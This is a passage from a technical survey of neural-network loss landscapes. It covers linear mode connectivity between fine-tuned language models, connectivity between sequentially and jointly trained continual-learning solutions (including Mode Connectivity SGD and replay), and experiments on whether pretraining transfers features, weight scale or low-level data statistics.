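Scores range from 0 to 1, so the guarantee is useful only while this limit is below 1. With σ = 0.003, the limit reaches 1 at a distance of about 0.0075. The Alpaca update was roughly 400 times that distance, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that common fine-tuning goes beyond the guaranteed region.

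### Measurements along the line

To find out whether two models are connected, one has to test the models between them. Kwok and colleagues found barriers between fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B, but these more recent tests mostly found no drop:

| Source | Ends of the line | Quantity measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* | two seeds of a Qwen3-4B fine-tune | loss on mathematics answers | rise of 0.004 at the midpoint |
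| Hoy and colleagues | Qwen3-4B trained by two methods | accuracy on four tasks | no significant drop |
| Baumann and colleagues | SmolLM2-1.7B before and after fine-tuning | accuracy on school mathematics | smooth change |
| Baumann and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | accuracy on coding problems | 63.4% and 68.8% at the ends, 18.2% between |

The comparison of two seeds is closest to the original experiments on images and BERT. Both runs fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on worked mathematics solutions, using LoRA on its attention layers. The two updates had a cosine of only 0.07 at the lowest learning rate and 0.36 at the highest, mainly because LoRA's added matrices start from random values. So two runs can move in almost unrelated directions and still be connected. But one pair of runs is not enough to rule out a small second cluster like the one BERT showed on MNLI.

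The same study reports a barrier between a model trained with DPO, which teaches a model to prefer the better of two answers, and one trained with RIFT, which weights solutions by their reward. The reported losses along the path from the RIFT model to the DPO model are 3.82, 7.06 and 8.64. But 8.64 is the loss of the DPO model itself, so none of the reported values is higher than the loss of the worse model.

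If the three losses come from the midpoint, the three-quarter point and the end of the line, we can calculate both the barrier and the convexity gap. The RIFT model's loss is 2.25, so the weighted average of the two endpoint losses at the three-quarter point is 7.04, and the loss there is only 0.02 higher. The convexity gap is larger, at least 0.83, because the baseline between the midpoint and the DPO model is 6.23 at the same point. The line therefore has almost no barrier in the usual sense, although the loss bulges upward between the midpoint and the DPO model.

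The loss is also a poor measure of the DPO model's ability. It was calculated on the bare final answer placed directly after the question, but this model usually writes a long solution first. The DPO model had the highest loss of the models on these lines but also the best accuracy, 93.5% on school mathematics.

The paper also concludes that online GRPO, which trains on answers the model generates during training, leaves the basin of the supervised models, because its update is nearly perpendicular to theirs. But the paper reports no interpolation for the GRPO model, and its own two seeds show that models with nearly perpendicular updates can be connected.

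### What the comparison with evolution strategies shows

Hoy and colleagues compared GRPO with evolution strategies, a method that tries many random changes to the weights and moves towards those that score well. They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B with each method on four tasks in turn, then measured accuracy at five points on the line between the two copies' weights, including the copies themselves. The models in between often matched or outperformed both copies.

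The two updates had very different lengths, 173 for evolution strategies and 1.84 for GRPO. Hoy and colleagues explain the longer one as mostly a random walk. In directions that don't affect the score, the random changes accumulate, and after T steps the expected squared length of the update is

α²·d·T / N,

where α is the learning rate, d is the number of weights and N is the number of random changes tried at each step. With their settings (α = 0.00075 and N = 30) and four billion weights, this gives a length of 87 after the 100 steps of the first task and 173 after all 400 steps. The measured lengths were 87 and 173.

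The GRPO model is so close to the checkpoint that the line between it and the evolution-strategies model is almost the same as the line from the checkpoint to the evolution-strategies model. Most of that line's length comes from random noise, with a typical change of about 0.0027 per weight. Qwen2.5-7B lost only a few points in coding at a similar noise level. The missing barrier therefore mostly shows again that these models tolerate noise, and it is weak evidence about whether two models trained by gradient descent share a basin.

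### Where interpolation fails

Baumann and colleagues fine-tuned SmolLM2-1.7B on 99,000 worked mathematics problems and saved 15 checkpoints, the last after 20,000 steps. They tested four models on the line between the starting model and each checkpoint and found no pronounced drop in accuracy. These lines all begin at the starting model, so they don't show whether accuracy would drop between two separately fine-tuned models.

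The drop between Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Coder appeared at all three sizes tested, from 1.5 to 7 billion weights. It also appeared in the 7B models' average score on four tests of general knowledge and reasoning, where the two models scored 68.8% and 65.1% but a model between them scored 43.8%. Qwen2.5-Coder was trained from Qwen2.5, so a common origin alone does not guarantee connectivity.

The theorem could still hold if Qwen2.5-Coder's training, on about 5.5 trillion tokens, is too extensive to count as fine-tuning. It would then apply only up to some amount of training, and these experiments leave a wide range in which that limit could lie. The longest SmolLM2 run covered at most 0.7 billion tokens, about one eight-thousandth as many. The models and training data also differed, so the amount of training may not be the only cause of the different results.

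### Seeds and behaviour outside the training data

Hoy and colleagues provide some evidence that seeds affect how a large model changes outside its training task. Using three seeds per method, they measured the ratio of the change in the model's outputs on the other three tasks to the change on the training task. The ratio averaged 0.23 for GRPO, with a standard deviation of 0.11 across seeds, and 0.53 for evolution strategies, with a standard deviation of 0.41. The side effects therefore varied considerably between seeds, especially with evolution strategies. But the ratio measures only how much the outputs changed, so it doesn't show which rule the model follows, and the researchers did not compare it with barriers between seeds.

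None of these studies measured loss barriers across many models fully fine-tuned from the same billion-weight checkpoint. None interpolated between two reinforcement-learning runs that differed only in their seed, or tested whether a barrier predicts different answers on a diagnostic set like HANS. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* measures loss barriers at this scale, but between independently trained models, so its results don't apply to runs from a shared checkpoint. If a large model had a second cluster as rare as BERT's on MNLI, an experimenter would need about 18 seeds to have a 90% chance of getting at least one model in it.

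## How are sequentially and jointly trained solutions connected?

A network that learns tasks one after another usually ends up much worse at the early ones than a network that learns them all together. But in small image classifiers, the loss on each task stays low along the straight line between the weights reached just after learning that task in sequence and the weights reached by joint training. This holds if joint training starts from the weights that sequential training reached after the first task, and if the tasks have something in common. The evidence from large pretrained models is only indirect.

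Continual learning means training one network on a series of tasks when data from earlier tasks is missing or scarce. Its central problem is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task changes the weights so much that performance on earlier tasks collapses. For example, a network trained in sequence with plain SGD on 20 tasks of recognising digits, each with a different rotation, averaged 46.3% accuracy across all the tasks, while joint training reached 89.8%.

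### Two ways to add a second task

These figures come from *Linear Mode Connectivity in Multitask and Continual Learning* by Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues (2020), who asked how sequentially and jointly trained solutions are related in weight space. They first trained a network on task 1, reaching weights w₁. From w₁, they trained on task 2 alone to get the sequential solution w₂, and separately on both tasks together to get the multitask solution w₂*.

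Multitask training normally starts from random weights with all the data. The researchers started it from w₁ instead, so that the sequential and joint runs would differ as little as possible apart from their data. For longer series of tasks, they added each new task to the joint loss in turn. The shared starting point, w₁, was a small network trained on one task, not a large pretrained model.

They used two benchmarks with five tasks each. In Rotated MNIST, every task contains the same handwritten digits, turned a further 22.5° each time. In Split CIFAR-100, every task has five different classes of picture. They did not tune the training settings, and chose the rotation to make forgetting worse. The results for the first two tasks were:

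| Line | Loss measured on | Loss along the line |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ to w₂* | task 1 | stays low |
| w₂ to w₂* | task 2 | stays low |
| w₁ to w₂ | task 1 | rises |

The lines from w₁ and w₂ to later multitask solutions also had low loss, while the lines to later sequential solutions did not.

The rise in task 1 loss between w₁ and w₂ is not necessarily a barrier, since the network performs poorly on task 1 at w₂. The lines to w₂* are more informative because both endpoints have low loss on the task being measured, yet the loss could still have risen between them.

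Distance from w₁ in weight space did not indicate which solution had forgotten task 1. After five tasks, the multitask solution was further from w₁ than the sequential solution, yet it still performed well on task 1. Centered kernel alignment, which compares the networks' internal activations, was hardly more useful because both solutions had similar scores. The paper's text and figure caption also contradict each other about which solution was more similar to w₁.

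### A second-order estimate of forgetting

A longer move can cause less forgetting if it goes in a direction where the loss on task 1 is flat. To see this, let d = w₂ − w₁ be the change in the weights while learning task 2. Near w₁, the loss on task 1 is approximately

L₁(w₁ + d) ≈ L₁(w₁) + g·d + ½·dᵀHd,

where g is the slope of the loss at w₁ and H is the Hessian, the table of its second derivatives, which gives the curvature in every direction. If training on task 1 has finished, the slope is close to zero and the middle term drops out. The forgetting, meaning the rise in the loss on task 1, is then

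L₁(w₂) − L₁(w₁) ≈ ½·dᵀHd ≤ ½·λ_max·‖d‖²,

where λ_max is the curvature in the sharpest direction.

Suppose a network has only two weights, and the loss on task 1 has a curvature of 4 along the first and 0.01 along the second. Here are two possible moves:

| Change in the weights | Distance | Estimated forgetting | Upper limit from distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1.0 | ½ × (4 × 0.36 + 0.01 × 0.64) = 0.72 | 2.0 |
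| (0.1, 2.0) | 2.0 | ½ × (4 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 4) = 0.04 | 8.0 |

The second move is twice as long but causes only about one-eighteenth as much forgetting. The upper limit on forgetting is still higher for the second move because it assumes that each move goes entirely in the sharpest direction.

Forgetting of this kind needs no barrier, because the network simply climbs the side of the valley for task 1.

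### The fifty sharpest directions

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested this account on Rotated MNIST. They estimated the 50 directions of highest curvature around w₁ and measured the cosine between each direction and the moves from w₁ to the sequential solution w₂ and the multitask solution w₂*. After five passes through the data per task, the move to w₂ overlapped with the sharpest directions, while the move to w₂* was nearly perpendicular to all 50.

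The sequential move's overlap with the 50 directions is stronger evidence than the joint move's lack of overlap. The network had roughly 80,000 to 90,000 weights, so a random direction would typically have a cosine of only about 0.003 with any one of the 50. A near-zero cosine therefore doesn't show that joint training actively moves the weights away from those directions. But a sizeable overlap is very unlikely by chance, so learning task 2 alone seems to push the weights in the directions to which task 1 is most sensitive.

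Avoiding the sharp directions was not enough to prevent forgetting. When the researchers trained for 20 passes per task instead of five, neither move overlapped with the 50 directions, but the sequential solution still forgot task 1. They conclude that the curvature must have changed on the way to w₂, so the second-order estimate made at w₁ no longer applied. On their account, the multitask solutions stay in the region where that estimate holds.

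Alternatively, the estimate might still hold, with the forgetting coming from directions outside the top 50. Longer training usually moves the weights further, and a long move can raise the loss substantially even where curvature is low. With a curvature of 0.02 and a move of length 10, the estimate gives ½ × 0.02 × 100 = 1.0, a large rise for cross-entropy. Comparing the full value of ½·dᵀHd with the measured rise in loss would distinguish the two explanations.

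Several continual-learning methods rely on this estimate. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), for example, penalises changes to weights along which the old loss curves steeply. Verwimp, De Lange and Tuytelaars (2021), in *Rehearsal revealed*, object that this describes the low-loss region by its curvature at a single point. It implies that the contours of equal loss are ellipses, but the contours they mapped were not.

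### What the connection depends on

The connection depended on a shared start on Split CIFAR-100 but not on the MNIST tasks. When Mirzadeh and colleagues began joint training on Split CIFAR-100 from other random weights, a region of high loss separated the multitask solutions from w₁ and w₂. The MNIST result matches the copying experiment of Frankle and colleagues, in which a small digit classifier was the only network whose copies stayed connected from the beginning of training.

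The tasks also need some shared structure. To test this, the researchers used MNIST digits as task 1 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, as task 2. They then added random noise to the clothing pictures or assigned random labels to some of them. The more noise or random labels they added, the higher the loss on task 2 rose between w₂ and w₂*.

This suggests the result has limits. Digits and clothes have little in common, yet the solutions were connected until the researchers corrupted the data, so the tasks may only need to share basic image features, such as edges and shapes. But random labels also force a network to memorise individual pictures, which could move the weights further from w₁. The experiment doesn't separate that effect from the loss of shared structure.

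### Mode Connectivity SGD

If a good joint solution has low-loss lines to the sequential ones, a training method can look for weights with such lines. Mirzadeh and colleagues built a method on this idea, called Mode Connectivity SGD. Suppose that mₜ₋₁ are the weights it found for the first t − 1 tasks. When task t arrives, the method works in two stages:

1. Train on task t alone, starting from mₜ₋₁, to get the sequential solution wₜ.
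2. Find new weights w that have a low-loss line to mₜ₋₁ on the old tasks and to wₜ on the new task. These become mₜ.

The loss for the second stage is

Σ over α of [ L_old( mₜ₋₁ + α(w − mₜ₋₁) ) + Lₜ( wₜ + α(w − wₜ) ) ].

At α = 1, both terms are evaluated at w itself, which gives the ordinary joint loss. Smaller values of α add points on the two lines. The researchers found that five equally spaced points on each line were enough.

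The old data is no longer available, so the method estimates L_old from a small replay memory of one example per class per task. After 20 tasks, the memory holds 200 images on the MNIST benchmarks and 100 on Split CIFAR-100. A network can easily memorise so few images and still do badly on the old tasks. The researchers hoped that requiring low loss along the whole line would make up for some of the missing data.

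The published pseudocode differs slightly from the formula. By the chain rule, the gradient from a point at position α should be multiplied by α, so points near the old weights should count for less. The pseudocode omits this factor, which gives those points more influence than the formula does.

These are the average accuracies over all tasks after learning 20 of them in turn, with one pass through the data for each task (five for the first CIFAR task):

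| Method | Permuted MNIST | Rotated MNIST | Split CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 44.4% | 46.3% | 40.4% |
| EWC | 70.7% | 48.5% | 42.7% |
| Ordinary replay | 72.4% | 69.2% | 46.9% |
| Stable SGD | 80.1% | 70.8% | 59.9% |
| Mode Connectivity SGD | 85.3% | 82.3% | 63.3% |
| Joint training | 89.5% | 89.8% | 68.8% |

Using the same amount of memory as ordinary replay, Mode Connectivity SGD closed about 64% of the gap between ordinary replay and joint training on Rotated MNIST, and 75% on Split CIFAR-100.

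However, not all of this improvement comes from the lines. In its first stage, the method uses the training settings of Stable SGD, which include dropout (randomly switching off neurons) and a learning rate that falls from task to task. Stable SGD stores no old examples, yet it beat ordinary replay on all three benchmarks. The method beat Stable SGD by 11.5 points on Rotated MNIST but by only 3.4 on Split CIFAR-100. The experiments don't include Stable SGD with ordinary replay, which would show how much the points along the lines contribute beyond the memory and the training settings.

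The method found the intended connections. On both Rotated MNIST and Split CIFAR-100, the test loss on task 1 was nearly flat along the lines from w₁ to the weights found after 5, 10, 15 and 20 tasks. This result goes beyond what the method directly enforces, since each update considers only the line to the previous combined weights and measures the old loss only on stored examples.

### Where ordinary replay ends up

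Ordinary replay mixes stored examples into each training batch, so it only approximates joint training. Verwimp and colleagues examined where in the loss landscape this leaves the network, using series of tasks from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Mini-ImageNet (a 100-class subset of ImageNet) with 50 to 100 stored images per task.

At first, the network moved towards the solution for the new task alone, because the new images produced much larger gradients. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the score of the correct class is p − 1, where p is the probability the network gives that class. This is −0.01 for a well-learned old image with p = 0.99, and −0.80, or 80 times as large, for a new image with p = 0.20. New images therefore dominate the updates until the loss on the old ones has risen enough to balance them. The network's path then bent and followed the edge of the region where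 loss on the stored images was low.

The researchers measured the loss on straight lines from w₁ to the replay solutions after two and five tasks. They repeated this 100 times on Mini-ImageNet, with different starting weights and stored images. Test loss on task 1 rose steadily along the line, so there was no ridge higher than both ends. The barrier height could still be above zero, because the loss could rise quickly at first and then level off. They also trained two networks from the same w₁ with different stored images, and the loss did not rise between them.

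Replay thus kept the network in or at the edge of the first task's low-loss region, but in a part where it generalized poorly. At the end of training, the loss on the stored images of task 1 was zero, while the loss on its test images was much higher. The two losses are similar near w₁ but differ near the edge of the region, where replay takes the network.

If this diagnosis is right, moving back from the edge should help, so Verwimp and colleagues added a few training steps on only the stored images after each task. With 100 stored images, average accuracy after five tasks rose from 72.9% to 82.3% on MNIST and from 25.7% to 29.8% on Mini-ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 46.7% to 47.4%, which is within the variation between runs. With 1,000 stored images, the gain on MNIST was only 1.6 points, which is consistent with the problem coming from having too few examples.

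Staying in the first task's region may also become a disadvantage as tasks are added, because the set of weights that suit every task can only shrink. Verwimp and colleagues suggest that this is why GDumb, a simple method that trains a new network from scratch on the stored images, outperformed many continual-learning methods.

### Does pretraining prevent forgetting by flattening the loss?

The experiments so far began with random weights. In *An Empirical Investigation of the Role of Pre-training in Lifelong Learning*, Mehta, Patil and colleagues (2021) compared random and pretrained starting weights for ResNet-18 and for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Before pretraining ResNet-18, they removed 267 classes from ImageNet so that pretraining would not cover the classes in CIFAR-100.

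Pretraining reduced forgetting on every benchmark. The researchers attribute this to flatter minima, which they measured by how far the loss can rise within a small neighbourhood of the weights. The table gives forgetting (the average drop in accuracy on earlier tasks, in percentage points) and sharpness for plain sequential training:

| Benchmark | Forgetting, random start | Forgetting, pretrained | Sharpness, random start | Sharpness, pretrained |
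|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split CIFAR-100 (20 tasks) | 39.1 | 13.8 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| Five image datasets | 51.5 | 38.3 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| Five text datasets | 36.7 | 16.7 | 32.7 | 28.3 |
| Split YahooQA (question topics) | 26.4 | 9.5 | 10.4 | 8.8 |

They also measured the loss on an early task along straight lines from its solution to later solutions. The loss rose much more gradually in pretrained networks, even though these had moved about as far as the networks without pretraining in the examples they mapped.

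The sharpness figures don't track forgetting closely, though. Pretraining cut sharpness about twentyfold on the five image datasets but forgetting by only a quarter, while on the text benchmarks it cut sharpness by about 15% and forgetting by more than half. (Measured over a larger neighbourhood, sharpness on the five text datasets fell by 40%.) Training the pretrained ResNet-18 with sharpness-aware minimization reduced forgetting on the five image datasets from 38.3 to 25.6 points, but measured sharpness stayed at 0.1.

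In the second-order estimate, forgetting depends on the curvature in the direction that the next task pushes the weights. The sharpness measure takes the worst case among 100 random dimensions out of millions, so it can easily miss that direction, which may explain the mismatch. The gradual rise in loss along the actual lines is therefore better evidence for the flatness account than the sharpness scores are.

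Mehta and colleagues also ran Mode Connectivity SGD from both starts, which shows how useful the low-loss lines remain after pretraining:

| Benchmark and start | Plain sequential training | Ordinary replay | Mode Connectivity SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split CIFAR-100, random | 38.9% | 48.6% | 62.2% |
| Split CIFAR-100, pretrained | 82.0% | 84.4% | 84.7% |
| Five image datasets, random | 33.7% | 50.6% | 71.3% |
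| Five image datasets, pretrained | 57.2% | 70.7% | 81.9% |

With a pretrained start, the method's advantage over replay almost disappeared on Split CIFAR-100, where the tasks are similar. It remained large on the five datasets, which range from digits to clothing to photographs. On Split CIFAR-100, the method still reduced forgetting to 8.5 points, from 11.4 with replay, but it learned each new task slightly less well. Sharpness-aware minimization without stored examples did better on that benchmark, at 88.3%.

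These experiments did not include a jointly trained solution. They show that the method works with pretrained networks, but not whether low-loss lines would connect a joint solution to the sequential ones.

### Training does not follow the straight line

A low-loss line from w₁ to the joint solution means that a network could in principle learn the second task without getting worse at the first. In practice, its performance on the first task often drops sharply just after training on the second begins, then recovers. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) points out that this drop, called the stability gap, occurs even with full replay, when all the data from the first task is still available. Since a better path should exist, the paper argues that continual learning needs to change how training moves through weight space, as well as which loss it minimizes.

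Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, directly compared the path of training with the straight line. They trained small networks to balance a pole in two simulated environments, CartPole and InvertedPendulum. The three tasks in each environment had the same physics and rewards, but each applied a different random rotation or reflection to the four sensor readings. An agent learned task 1, then tasks 1 and 2 together, then all three, so each solution after the first was a joint solution.

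They repeated this with 50 seeds for each of four learning algorithms and measured the reward on task 1. During training, it dropped sharply after at least one change of task with every algorithm. On the straight lines between successive solutions, the result depended on the algorithm:

| Environment | Average reward stayed close to that of the ends | Average reward fell clearly between the ends |
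|---|---|---|
| CartPole | SAC-D | DQN |
| InvertedPendulum | SAC | DDPG |

For SAC and SAC-D, a straight path through good agents existed, but training followed a different one. For DQN and DDPG, the straight path also passed through worse agents, despite the shared start and almost identical tasks. The environment can't explain the difference, because each environment produced both results. A high learning rate is also an unlikely cause, because SAC-D had the highest rate of the four. So the connection that Mirzadeh and colleagues found in image classifiers does not necessarily extend to other kinds of training.

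Some recent applications rely on a narrower claim about consecutive solutions. *FreeMOCA* (2026), a method for classifying malicious software, interpolates between consecutive solutions and keeps no old examples. Mode Connectivity SGD has to store some, as *Towards Better Plasticity-Stability Trade-off in Incremental Learning* (2021) notes. *FreeMOCA* reports that the lines between consecutive solutions often have low loss, and argues that this should hold when curvature is limited and the tasks change little. That is compatible with the rise in loss between w₁ and w₂ on Rotated MNIST, where the researchers had deliberately made forgetting severe. *Generalizable and Adaptive Continual Learning Framework for AI-generated Image Detection* (2026) likewise looks for low-loss paths between old and new detectors as new image generators appear.

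### Sequential and mixed training in language models

The second-order estimate can also explain why Baumann and colleagues often got better average results from GPT-2 by keeping only part of each update. Let F be the average loss across their ten kinds of text, and d the change in the weights from training on one kind. Moving a fraction λ of the way changes F by about

λ·(g·d) + ½·λ²·dᵀHd,

where g and H are now the slope and Hessian of F. The slope is not zero here, because the average loss has not reached its minimum. If g·d is negative and dᵀHd is positive, the best fraction is −(g·d) / (dᵀHd), or 1 if this is larger than 1. With g·d = −0.4 and dᵀHd = 1, it is 0.4. Moving that far lowers the average loss by 0.08, whereas the full move raises it by 0.10.

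Their results fit this account. When the model was trained in blocks of 512 consecutive batches of one kind of text, keeping 60% of each update improved the average by 0.463 bits per token over the original model. Keeping the whole update improved it by 0.386, or by 0.412 when the learning rate was reduced to 60% of its original value. But in a related experiment that began with random weights, training on a shuffled mixture of all the text beat every version of sequential training.

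*Diffract* (2026) reports a similar gap between interpolated and jointly trained models at a larger scale. Separate copies of language models with 1, 7 and 13 billion weights were pretrained further on mathematics, code, instructions or general text, for 10 to 20 billion tokens. Interpolation between the copies worked better when they shared more pretraining. After 20 billion tokens of shared pretraining, the interpolated models did worse than the weighted average of the two copies' performance. After 400 billion tokens they were about equal to it, and after 4 trillion they were better, especially at the 7-billion size.

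More pretraining therefore made these models easier to interpolate, whereas Kwok and colleagues found that it could raise the barriers between fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B. The two studies measured different things, since the copies in *Diffract* were trained on different kinds of text. Even with the most pretraining, the interpolated models did worse than models trained on a mixture of both kinds of text. So the line between two specialised models can have no barriers and still not pass through the solution that joint training finds. A direct test of the result from small image networks would measure the loss on mathematics along the line from the mathematics model to the mixture model, and the loss on general text along the line from the text model to the mixture model.

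## Does pretraining transfer features or low-level statistics?

Pretraining transfers features, which seem to account for most of the gain in final accuracy when the new task resembles the old one. The gain in training speed depends less on features, since it persists on images with shuffled pixels. Neyshabur and colleagues attribute this remaining speedup to low-level statistics of the data, but better-scaled weights probably explain part of it. Language models can benefit from pretraining on nonsense, partly because they learn general operations such as copying.

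### What the two hypotheses predict

A network pretrained on photographs has units that respond to edges, textures and parts of objects. If transfer works by feature reuse, the fine-tuned network does better because the new task involves the same patterns. The benefit should then shrink as the new images look less like photographs and disappear when they contain none of those patterns.

Low-level statistics include the average brightness of an image's pixels and how much brightness varies among them. Pretraining may produce weights that suit inputs with these statistics, whatever the images show. If so, pretraining should still help however the pixels are rearranged, since rearranging them doesn't change their values.

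Ordinary fine-tuning gives some support to both hypotheses. Neyshabur and colleagues found that ImageNet pretraining improved accuracy most on photographs, as feature reuse predicts. But it also helped on chest X-rays and quickdraw sketches, and pretrained networks learned faster on all four datasets tested. These results can't separate the hypotheses, because even a crude sketch has edges that a pretrained network can detect.

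### The block-shuffling test

Neyshabur and colleagues disrupted the patterns in the target images by cutting each 224-by-224-pixel image into equal blocks and shuffling them. Large blocks leave parts of objects intact, while small ones leave only bits of texture. One-pixel blocks turn the image into noise, but each pixel keeps its colour. In the most extreme version, they also shuffled the red, green and blue values independently, so only the collection of values remained.

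The researchers trained networks on these images from the ImageNet checkpoint and from random weights. They turned off random cropping and flipping, which made training very unstable on shuffled images. To compare the final test accuracies, they calculated the relative benefit of pretraining:

(A_pre − A_rand) / A_pre,

where A_pre is the accuracy from the pretrained start and A_rand the accuracy from the random one. In their main experiments on unshuffled clipart, these were 74.32% and 57.91%, which gives 16.41 / 74.32, or 22%. The division makes tasks of different difficulty easier to compare, but it can also make a small gain look large. Accuracies of 5% and 4% would give a relative benefit of 20%, from a gain of one percentage point.

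Their measure of training speed was the average training accuracy over 100 passes through the data, which is higher for networks that learn early.

Final accuracy fell as the blocks shrank, whether networks started from pretrained or random weights. The relative benefit of pretraining also shrank on photographs and clipart, as feature reuse predicts, but not on quickdraw. Pretrained networks learned at a fairly stable pace at every block size, while randomly initialised networks slowed drastically with smaller blocks, so the speed advantage of pretraining grew as the recognisable features disappeared.

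Neyshabur and colleagues conclude that feature reuse is very important, but that low-level statistics also bring significant benefits, especially in training speed. The evidence for feature reuse is good. The conclusion about statistics is less secure, because shuffling changes only the target images, not the pretrained weights. The test shows that some of the benefit remains without recognisable patterns in the images, but this could come from a property of the weights that makes a network easier to train on any data, whatever its pixel statistics.

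The quickdraw result hints that the benefit doesn't come from matching statistics. Line drawings on a plain background have a very different distribution of pixel values from photographs, so a benefit from matching statistics should be weakest there, but quickdraw is where the relative benefit held up. This is only weak evidence, because shuffled drawings retain little except the amount of ink. Accuracy over 345 classes must therefore be very low, which makes the relative benefit imprecise.

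The speed measure also needs careful interpretation. As the blocks got smaller, test accuracy fell while training accuracy stayed fairly stable, so the pretrained networks must increasingly have been memorising individual images. Their speed advantage at the smallest block sizes is therefore largely an advantage in memorising noise. The gap also depends on the learning rate. On unshuffled images, pretrained networks generally did better with the lower of two rates and networks trained from scratch with the higher one, so using the same rate for both can favour one of them.

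### Weight scale

The size of the weights is one property that could help on any data. Each layer of a network multiplies the signals passing forward and the gradients passing back. Over 50 layers, a gradient that grows by 10% at each layer becomes 117 times as large, while one that shrinks by 10% at each layer falls to about 0.5% of its original size. Pretraining may simply leave the weights at a size that avoids both problems.

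In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) tested whether pretraining transfers more than low-level statistics to medical imaging. They replaced the weights in each layer of an ImageNet-pretrained network with random draws from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the original weights. This keeps the scale of the weights but destroys every feature. On retinal photographs and chest X-rays, these networks trained considerably faster than networks with an ordinary random initialization.

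The effect on final performance was smaller. The table gives the AUC of a ResNet-50 at detecting a diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs:

| Training images | Pretrained weights | Pretrained scale only | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 94.8% | 94.4% | 93.3% |
| 50,000 | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.3% |
| 100,000 | 96.0% | 95.8% | 95.9% |

With 10,000 images, scale alone recovered 1.1 of the 1.5 points that pretraining added. With 100,000, pretraining added almost nothing. On the full dataset of about 250,000 images, it raised the AUC of ResNet-50 from 96.4% to 96.7%, and that of four smaller networks by at most 0.1 points. These results are therefore better evidence about training speed than about accuracy, and they come from a task where ImageNet features may be of little use.

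Raghu and colleagues also replaced the first layer's weights with Gabor filters, striped patterns that respond to edges in a particular direction. They generated the filters from a formula and left all other layers random. Training was as fast as with the pretrained first layer. So a benefit that comes from features may not require pretraining, if the features are simple enough to generate from a formula.

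### Smoother gradients

Pretrained weights can make training easier through more than their scale. In *Towards Understanding the Transferability of Deep Representations*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2019) found that the gradient grew quickly as it passed backwards through the layers of a randomly initialized ResNet-50, but stayed stable in one pretrained on ImageNet. A step along the gradient also changed the loss less abruptly in the pretrained network, which makes training more predictable.

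Liu and colleagues explain this by the directions in which each layer enlarges or shrinks the gradient. Suppose a gradient has components of 10 and 1. A layer that multiplies these by 0.5 and 1.5 turns them into 5 and 1.5, so the gradient shrinks. A layer with the multipliers swapped turns them into 15 and 0.5, so the gradient grows, even though the two layers have weights of the same size. Liu and colleagues found that pretrained layers had small multipliers in the directions where the gradient was largest. Random weights with the same mean and variance as the pretrained ones would not reproduce this match, so starting from them probably misses part of the optimization benefit.

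Better-behaved gradients alone do not explain higher final accuracy. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues pretrained small LeNet networks, each on one of three datasets with the same number of images and classes: MNIST digits, the same digits upside down, or the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST. They then fine-tuned each network on 600 street photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset.

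Pretraining on upright digits improved test accuracy significantly, upside-down digits were slightly less useful, and clothing barely helped. Turning a picture upside down doesn't change its distribution of pixel values, so that distribution can't explain why upright digits helped more. The network pretrained on clothing should also have had well-scaled weights, yet it gained almost nothing. This supports feature reuse as the main source of final accuracy, although weight scale may matter less in a network as shallow as LeNet.

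Pretraining may also limit overfitting. The survey *Deep transfer learning for image classification* (Plested and Gedeon, 2022) describes it as a form of regularization. A small target dataset allows relatively few updates, so if the starting weights are good, there is little chance for them to grow large and fit noise.

Liu and colleagues similarly report that networks generalize better when they stay closer to the checkpoint, but their fine-tuning results only partly fit this. Networks fine-tuned on pictures of cars moved further from the checkpoint than those fine-tuned on birds (3.70 against 2.38 on the paper's measure), yet had a lower test error (14% against 21%). The difficulty of the task evidently affects test error too.

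### Pretraining on random labels

Another approach is to pretrain on labels that carry no meaning. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) pretrained a VGG-16 network on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels, so it could only memorise which label went with which image. They then rescaled the weights to their overall size before pretraining, so that a change of scale could not explain the results. Finally, they fine-tuned the network on 25,000 other images, with either real or random labels.

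The pretrained network still learned faster than one with random weights on both kinds of label, but on real labels it ended with lower test accuracy. Pretraining can therefore speed up training without improving test accuracy.

Maennel and colleagues trace much of the speed gain to the covariance of the image data, which describes how strongly pixels vary together. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, so small patches of an image differ mostly in smooth patterns and very little in fine checkerboards. The principal directions of the covariance are patterns whose strengths are uncorrelated across patches. They prove that, on average, training on random labels gives the first layer's weights the same principal directions as the data.

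The proof assumes normally distributed inputs with mean zero, and starting weights with no preferred direction. Let v₁ and v₂ be two principal directions of the data with different variances, and w the weights of a first-layer neuron after training. Flipping the sign of every input's component along v₁ leaves the distribution of the inputs unchanged. Random labels don't depend on the inputs, so the flip also leaves the distribution of training runs unchanged. The average of (w·v₁)(w·v₂) is therefore the same before and after the flip. But the flip reverses its sign, so the average must be zero. The weights, like the data, are thus uncorrelated along v₁ and v₂.

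Real images aren't normally distributed, but approximately the same alignment appeared on CIFAR-10, with both real and random labels. A small network with one convolutional layer trained almost exactly as fast from random filters drawn with the learned covariance as from the pretrained filters.

They then went a step further and built the starting weights from image statistics without any pretraining. After setting the first layer, they passed the images through it, calculated the covariance of its outputs, and used that to set the next layer. These are the accuracies of a network with three convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, with real labels:

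| Layers set from statistics | Test accuracy after 100 steps | Test accuracy after 1,000 steps | Training accuracy after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 31% | 53% | 58% |
| first | 33% | 55% | 61% |
| first two | 37% | 56% | 67% |
| all three | 40% | 56% | 68% |

This performed as well as transferring all three layers of a network trained on random labels. It is the clearest evidence that statistics of the data can speed up training without labels or learned object features. The advantage in test accuracy shrank from nine points to three during training.

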